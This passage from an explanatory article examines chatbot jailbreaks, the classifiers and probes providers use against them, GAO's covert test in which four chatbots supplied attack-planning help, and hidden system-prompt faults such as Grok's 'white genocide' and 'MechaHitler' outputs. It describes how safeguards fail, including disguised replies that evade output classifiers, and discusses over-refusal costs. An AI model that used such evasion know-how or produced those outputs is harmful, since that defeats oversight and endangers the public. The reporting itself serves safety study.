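For open models, competing objectives is the better explanation when the harm signal stays high but the refusal signal falls. Mismatched generalisation better explains why a defence trained on single messages fails in conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of their Llama model that had extra training to resist single-message jailbreaks. Automated multi-turn attempts succeeded against it 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original, although the automatic scoring was sometimes wrong. Shallow training helps explain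 why a small failure at the start can become a complete harmful answer.

The explanations are therefore compatible, but we don't know how much each contributes in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because outside researchers cannot examine those models' hidden states. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Wei and colleagues' account a prominent hypothesis and says the exact causes are not well enough understood.

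### Whether better training removes the weakness

Refusals may be weak because of how developers train them, and there is good evidence that better training can help. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they repeated the test, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens already in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The model lost little of its general quality. But another type of attack, which adds computer-generated text to the request, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

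Newer methods also affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests but only slightly on general tasks. These results show that safety training need not be shallow. However, they come from each method's own developers, and a deeper effect on familiar kinds of request does not guarantee a refusal when a request takes an unfamiliar form.

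Researchers disagree about how shallow safety training still is in current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as shallow and uses this by training a model to start with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls truly deep alignment an open challenge and introduces safety while the model is still learning from general text, a change Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for shallowness comes from selected models and does not establish a general rule.

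In tests, some companies' systems have been much easier to jailbreak than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four commercial systems in July 2026. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. There were 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 that experts put together also produced none for Claude or GPT.

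None of the 1,000 random attempts worked, but the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%. The pool contained more than 100 million possible combinations, so several hundred thousand could work. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the system's responses. They also tested complete systems, in which separate filters may stop a reply the model would have given, so the results cannot show how much of the resistance comes from better refusal training.

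## How providers block jailbreaks, and how well it works

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all say they use several layers of protection, since refusal training alone can fail. These include classifiers that check messages and replies, monitoring that can get an account suspended, and fixes for reported weaknesses. Anthropic says it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

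### Refusals and partial answers

Refusal training used to teach models mainly to refuse outright. OpenAI has since moved towards partial safe answers, in which the model helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest. For example, if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the model might explain how to recover their own account. OpenAI's published rules, which FedScoop quotes, still call for a refusal when the context points to an illegal purpose, even if the same information would be fine in another conversation.

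A partial answer gives the user less reason to reword the question. But the model still has to identify which part is harmless, and misleading context can make it get that wrong too. Providers therefore add checks outside the model.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier is a separate model, so wording that gets past the chatbot's refusal training may not get past the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair of classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

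The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. Software translated and reworded them and applied known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden subject in many forms. This addresses mismatched generalisation by widening the range of inputs that the training covers. The researchers also added harmless conversations to teach the classifiers what not to block.

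The input classifier checks the user's message. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply, so a user may see an answer break off partway.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have offered it to the public.

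The researchers then built a less restrictive version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Before the test that produced the 86%, Sharma and colleagues discarded any attempt that failed against a model without refusal training, so the figure does not mean that most jailbreaks work on Claude without classifiers. They also tested a random sample of the messages people had sent during the bounty programme. Of these, 16% succeeded against a model without refusal training, 14% against the normal model and 0.5% against the normal model with both classifiers. In both tests, refusal training stopped about one in seven or eight of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped around 95% of the rest.

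Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. In nine of the reports, the jailbreak got usable answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, making a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the person can't try again or look elsewhere. The argument is also weaker for harms that need only one answer.

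Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme did eventually find one universal jailbreak, according to the company's later summary.

### A cheaper version in 2026

The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the test.

Anthropic's researchers set out to reduce both drawbacks and fix a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could disguise a reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that processed the reply without the question. Disguising replies made the model less capable, and two such methods cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

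The researchers' solution was a classifier that processes the question and the reply together. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so they added a much cheaper check called a linear probe. A probe uses the hidden states that the model has already computed while writing its reply:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of hidden-state numbers, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The function σ converts a score of any size into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

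In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The software then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. For example, if the probe's score is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −1 (27%), the combined score is 0.65 (about 66%).

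Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a serious failure when a single jailbreak method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
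| One classifier for question and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The finished system clearly saves a lot of computing. If the older pair in this table used about as much computing as the 2025 classifiers, the finished system would add a little under 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

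The evidence for stronger protection is thinner because there were so few failures. If the finished system failed as often as the older pair, testers would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts. Assuming the attempts are independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older pair in their own table refused only 0.073%.

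No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the finished system in about 1,736 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the programme did find some for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so universal jailbreaks may exist even when testers in a bounty programme find none.

These classifiers also target only weapons. They would not flag a request for erotica or a fake news story, so most everyday jailbreaks have to be caught by refusal training or any other filters the provider uses. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for dangerous biology, with a fast topic filter that passes relevant messages to a slower check. Kumari reports that OpenAI is also developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and can interrupt a reply.

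### What stronger blocking costs other users

Any classifier will block some harmless messages, and since dangerous requests are rare, harmless ones can make up most of what it blocks. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 messages ask for help with a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those but blocks 0.05% of the harmless messages. It would block nine or ten dangerous requests and about 50 harmless ones. If it blocked 0.38% of the harmless messages, it would block about 380 of them.

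Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would encounter them more often than average.

Providers sometimes accept this deliberately. In a post on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity requests it wants to block. The classifiers stop requests inside the margin even though many are harmless, because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It does not intend to block ordinary debugging or lessons in computer security, but says the classifiers may sometimes do so. It also blocks professional security testing because it cannot yet reliably limit access to people it trusts.

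The way an assistant declines also matters to users. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment, users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. This gives providers a reason to prefer partial answers, but only when the model itself declines, because a classifier that cuts off a reply can't rewrite it to be more helpful.

Safety scores can be misleading if they ignore harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Scale AI's *Fortress* test therefore pairs each of its more than 1,000 harmful prompts with a harmless counterpart, and scores each model separately on risky answers and over-refusal.

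### Suspensions, bounties and patches

Providers can review conversations after the reply and suspend accounts, which doesn't undo an answer but can stop a persistent user from continuing. They may also treat some accounts as riskier than others. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, told government auditors that paid accounts in the United States pose less risk than free or foreign ones. An attacker can still buy a subscription, even if that is true on average.

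Providers also need to learn about jailbreaks they have missed. Anthropic pays outside researchers for universal jailbreaks. It also accepts reports of those found on social media and forums, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI describes a closer arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release that August, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks that could get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened those protections, and the institute tried again.

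AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that providers need to give outside researchers better ways to report what they find. In one 2026 case, researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images, and reported it to OpenAI in May. According to Malwarebytes, they had apparently received no answer when they published their account on 22 June, although OpenAI did respond when the BBC asked about it.

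OpenAI told the BBC that it had added more safeguards against "this type of prompt". But the researchers said that slightly changed prompts still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Graphic Online's reprint of the BBC's report, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, includes a redacted image that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak also worked on Grok in July.

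A patch can block a prompt and close variants of it without removing the weakness that made the prompt work. It still has some value, because many people copy jailbreaks from forums and won't know how to change one that has stopped working. It is less effective against someone willing to experiment.

### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested whether a determined user could get past all these layers in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They posed as ordinary users and did not tell the companies. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties or one meant to cause economic harm.

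GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that every chatbot's safeguards responded but that investigators got around them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It did not publish its prompts or name the chatbot behind each result.

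The chatbots refused some requests outright. Two platforms later removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. A deletion or suspension may come too late if the user already has an answer.

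One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's technology audits, said in a GAO video interview that the company's representatives had classed a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. He said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got the information they wanted. A defence can therefore fail despite a high refusal rate, because an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the few useful replies.

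The test cannot show which chatbot is safest. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. They also used different scenarios, so a difference between two chatbots' results might come from the task. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which had successors by the time the report came out.

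Anthropic's more important objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. GAO says the information was not new and that the chatbots combined it within hours, "rather than weeks or months". But it did not measure how long the same work would take without a chatbot, and told Anthropic that this was outside the scope of the investigation. The test is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of how much difference that made.

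OpenAI also said the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's replies from the outside sources and personal experience that the investigators had combined with them. GAO replied that ChatGPT had still supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the test. OpenAI also reran the requests that had produced 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of ChatGPT's original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. If those three were among the 325, they made up less than 1% of them.

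GAO's report includes no independent check of this replay. The replay also can't show what would have happened after Astra refused, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the older model's replies. A real attacker would have responded to Astra's refusals by trying something else.

### How much resistance differs between companies

Tests that run the same attacks on every system allow a fairer comparison. The July 2026 leaderboard by Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks and estimated the cost of finding one. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they put the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

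That last figure is a minimum for one search method, which combined publicly documented techniques. An attacker with a new idea might need less. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that providers could prevent many of the simpler jailbreaks with methods already in use elsewhere. The gap also limits what one careful company can achieve, because a person whom Claude refuses can take the same request to another chatbot.

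MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI, examined 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attempts than on normal safety questions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A user who sends one request will therefore tend to see stronger protection than one who keeps trying.

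### How to rate a jailbreak's severity

Many tests count a jailbreak as a success whether it gets a chatbot to swear or to write new malware, though the two call for very different responses. This difference mattered in 2026, when the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers. The company and the government had no agreed scale for discussing how serious the jailbreak was.

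In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | What it measures | What a 3 means |
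|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | How many kinds of task it works on | It works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | How much skill and effort it takes to use | A novice can use it with little effort to run an automated attack |
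| Ease of discovery | How hard it is to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two ease scores measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can copy would still get a low rating if it only produced something attackers could already buy.

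The same jailbreak's rating can also change over time. In July, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that closely resembles the Forum's. The draft includes a hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, but it would add nothing today because standard security tools already detect the flaw.

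Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for deciding which repairs are most urgent. But those tools include other chatbots, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model gets a lower score if a poorly protected one already gives attackers the same help, even though the better-protected model's safeguards have failed just as badly.

The Forum invited comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it could not be used to rate Mindgard's images or a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

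## Instructions the user cannot see

A user who asks an ordinary question, without attempting a jailbreak, can still get a strange reply because of text they never see. Much of that text is in the system prompt. A provider can edit this prompt without retraining the model, and the change can affect every user at once.

### How one line reaches every conversation

The software includes the same system prompt in the input for every reply, so a line about one subject is still there when the user asks about something else. Ordinary code could check whether a line is relevant before adding it, but the condition is usually written into the prompt, and the model has to work out whether it applies.

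The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two other models in June 2026. Willison reproduces the notice in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. The notice covers what Claude should do "if asked" about the suspension, but it is in the input even when someone wants a soup recipe. OpenAI's coding tool Codex likewise gets an instruction not to mention goblins unless they are relevant, whatever program the user is writing.

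Models usually ignore hidden instructions that don't apply, but even rare failures produce many off-topic replies across enough conversations. Suppose an irrelevant instruction adds 3 to the score (logit) of a token that leads into an unrelated topic. At temperature 1, this multiplies the token's odds by about 20, raising a probability of 0.1% to about 2%. If each conversation has one point where the reply could turn that way, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 off-topic replies instead of 1,000.

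Instructions in a system prompt can also conflict, especially when the prompt is long. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. In total, 286 prompts contained language calling for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Some of these pairs may not be contradictions, since the two instructions may apply to different situations. Prompts also get longer when providers add instructions to fix problems. Platformer describes such "hotfixes" in Claude's prompt, including a statement that Trump was president, added because Claude's knowledge stopped at October 2024.

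### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

The baseball reply was one of many in which Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. People who tagged the bot on X got these replies for several hours on 14 May 2025. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time that day. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

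Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one user had asked Grok about a wrestling match and another had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that Grok answered the HBO question briefly before turning to South Africa. But Czopek quotes a reply to a question about a pitcher's pay in which Grok never mentioned baseball. CNBC tried the bot and got similar replies, which makes it unlikely that the screenshots were forged or that the users had provoked the remarks.

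The remarks stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, the company published a statement saying that the change had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated its policies, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad replies.

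The explanation was plausible. Two computer scientists had already told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's replies very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt. Other methods take more work. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers had to find and amplify the parts of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge to make a version that kept bringing it up.

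xAI did not name the person who made the change or disclose what happened to them. Its statement also described the new instruction without giving the wording. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the line told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, or whether it was meant for questions about South Africa and Grok applied it too widely. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

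xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that described Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. That instruction was much harder to notice from the replies alone, because it left something out of a relevant answer. The May change gave itself away by turning up under posts about wrestling.

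### Grok and Hitler, July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, the company added lines to Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character, and posting antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which a user asked which historical figure would best deal with Jewish people, and Grok recommended Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

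xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday, which made it look like the cause. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company's post-mortem, published on the night of 11 July, gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to other code, made at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, which had added a set of old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use.

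xAI said it found the harmful lines through ablation, which means removing one part at a time and checking how the output changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. A third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over responding responsibly.

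If a line about matching the tone of a post caused the July fault, that fault was different from the one in May. The May change brought the same subject into unrelated threads, whereas the harm from the tone instruction would depend on the post, with little under one about baseball and a great deal under one by an extremist. The instruction would also explain how users could provoke the replies without an elaborate jailbreak.

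Two outside experts, neither with access to xAI's systems, gave broader explanations. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes seemed to have made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic material from the unfiltered internet text in its training data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on posts from X and that one sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies.

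Willison first guessed that the weekend's additions to Grok's system prompt were to blame, then added an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking. Bicking argued that such a small edit could not push other companies' models into racism and praise for Nazis. He thought that even if the edit triggered Grok's behaviour, Grok's susceptibility to it reflected looser safety work at xAI.

Musk's comments partly support Bicking. On 12 July, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The foundation model is the underlying language model, so Musk was blaming its training as well as its instructions.

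The timing supports xAI's account of the trigger. The "politically incorrect" line had been in place since the weekend, but the worst replies came in the hours after the code update. xAI also put a similar permission back into the prompt on 12 July, according to the change history reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), so it evidently did not regard that line as the main cause. But the two sets of instructions were in use together for part of the time, and nobody outside the company could repeat the ablations. Even a well-run ablation would show only that Grok behaved worse with those lines than without them. It would not explain why this model responded to them by praising Hitler, which is the part of the question that Hall, Bicking and Musk were addressing.

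### What became of xAI's promises

xAI did publish its prompts, and outsiders could use them. On 15 July 2025, the company announced fixes for two more faults in Grok 4, its new model. When someone asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison found the new lines on GitHub, including one that told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" rather than Musk's stated beliefs. Researchers also used the published material in an experiment. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests ways to detect political bias, took the Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline.

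However, the published record was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the "not afraid to offend" line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so someone who had read every version published before 8 July would not have known that Grok might receive it. He also criticised xAI for updating the collection by hand and recommended that its software publish each new prompt automatically.

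The company then seems to have stopped publishing changes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* still credited it with regular releases covering Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X. But on 31 May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, listed the last change as six months old. Providers seldom go that long without changing a prompt. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

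Outsiders can't inspect the review process, but the July fault suggests a possible gap in it. The old instructions came in through a code update, so a rule that covered only direct edits to the prompt might not have caught them. The monitoring also looks slow, since a team working around the clock could have switched the bot off sooner. xAI said it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company disabled the bot, probably at about 3 PM Pacific time.

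### Scripts, blocks and inserted reminders

Hidden layers other than the system prompt can also produce odd output, and some text on the screen does not come from the language model.

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths found its assistant, Olive, talking about its "mother". Comments from a Woolworths spokesperson suggest that staff had written the lines several years earlier, according to The Conversation, although they looked like something Olive's language model had made up. When a customer typed something that looked like a birthdate, the software probably matched it to a "fun fact" in an old decision tree, a set of fixed rules that link inputs to prepared replies. Woolworths removed the script after customers complained.

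In both this fault and Grok's in July, a newer product used old text left in the system in a setting the text's writers had not planned for. Retraining Olive's language model would have made no difference. Olive also gave wrong prices, which The Conversation attributes to a separate problem, a weak connection between the model and current price data.

A hidden layer outside the model can also stop a reply. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its reply and ended the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The message read "I'm unable to produce a response", whereas a refusal from the model itself usually gives a reason or offers an alternative.

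ChatGPT also failed when users asked it to read "reyam divad" ("David Mayer" backwards) from right to left. The message did not contain the name in its usual form, so the software was probably checking ChatGPT's reply as well as the user's words. A prompt that got the model to accept the request would not have helped.

Without an explanation, users guessed at the cause. Five threads on Reddit's conspiracy forum discussed the name, and many users thought it referred to a member of the Rothschild banking family. Turley had written that ChatGPT defamed him by inventing a claim of sexual harassment, which would give OpenAI a reason to block his name. Zittrain's case had no obvious explanation. The New York Times had cited work by both men in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but ChatGPT produced no errors when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit. OpenAI had not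 commented when the article appeared.

Providers may also add text partway through a conversation. In 2025, Anthropic added reminders to long Claude chats, and some users reported that Claude answered a reminder as if they had written it. This probably happened because the software placed the reminder inside the user's turn, where turn markers label text as the user's words. The model may then thank the user for the reminder or object to it. These reports come from individual users, so they don't show how common the problem was.

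Codex inserts text in a similar way. In April 2026, OpenAI added a feature that keeps the tool working towards a goal, and Willison found that it relies mainly on prompts the software adds automatically at the end of a turn. These prompts do what the user wants because the user set the goal. Inserted text causes problems when it concerns something the user has not raised, or when the model attributes it to the wrong author.

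Even developers who write their own system prompt may not control all the hidden text. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model. The model gave the correct date, though he had not supplied it. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text alongside his. Another user extracted what appeared to be the full hidden prompt, which also set a default length for answers. Willison thought it was probably genuine but could not confirm it.

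### What published prompts show

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, along with a log of changes. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none for their leading systems. Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice commit to including the system prompt in a report on each model.

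When a provider publishes dated versions of its prompts, outsiders can see when its instructions changed. Neumann and colleagues compared versions of Claude's prompt and found that, within months, Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of this kind. A novelist whose requests were suddenly refused could check the published prompts for such a change. Without them, the novelist might blame the model or their own wording.

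Published prompts can still omit most of the full text. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. For four of the five models, the leaked text contained between 76% and 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences, so the two versions appear to share a core text. Most of the extra material was about tools, such as those for searching the web or handling files.

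The omission makes safety rules seem more prominent. They made up 34.5% of the published prompts on average but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. Multiplying those shares by the average prompt lengths gives roughly 1,060 words of safety rules in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one, so some of the unpublished text may also concern safety. The estimate is rough because the software that sorted the paragraphs was right in only 35 of the 48 cases the researchers checked.

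Leaked prompts fill some of the gap but are less reliable. They may be incomplete, altered or partly reconstructed, and 341 of the 407 files in the collection had no matching copy elsewhere. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from the user's point of view, compared copies of the same product's prompt from several sources and found that they largely agreed. This is some evidence that they are accurate, but copies of one faulty leak would also agree. Leaks are especially poor evidence of change over time. In Patsakis and colleagues' data, one leaked series of Claude prompts changed by about 15,000 words per version, counting additions and deletions, while Anthropic's published series for its Sonnet and Opus models changed by about 1,300 to 1,400.

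Even a complete prompt would not explain every change in an assistant's behaviour. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that migration is a genetic threat to ethnic groups. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this claim. In late October and early November 2025, the website version of Grok 4 gave it scores between 10 and 92 out of 100, with an average of 33. A week later, the scores were between 70 and 75. Through the API, the same model averaged about 25 both times.

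Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, between the two rounds of tests, but the researchers found no official documentation of it. The cause may have been a prompt change, or the website may have started sending questions to a different model. In late November, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 of its API tests, close to the website's new average of 71. Scarso and colleagues mention such rerouting as a possible influence on replies, and a published system prompt would not reveal it. Their first two rounds were exploratory and used fewer runs than the later ones.

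Most of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted providers to be open about system prompts. Providers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods and making safeguards harder to bypass. Many providers also tell the model not to reveal its prompt, but Patsakis and colleagues warn against relying on this, since their collection consists mostly of prompts that leaked anyway. It is harder to judge how often such instructions work, because a collection of leaked prompts leaves out those that stayed secret.

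## Habits picked up in training

A habit learned in training is harder to remove than a bad line in a system prompt, because it persists whatever the prompt contains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit. Over several versions, ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins more and more often in answers on unrelated topics.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

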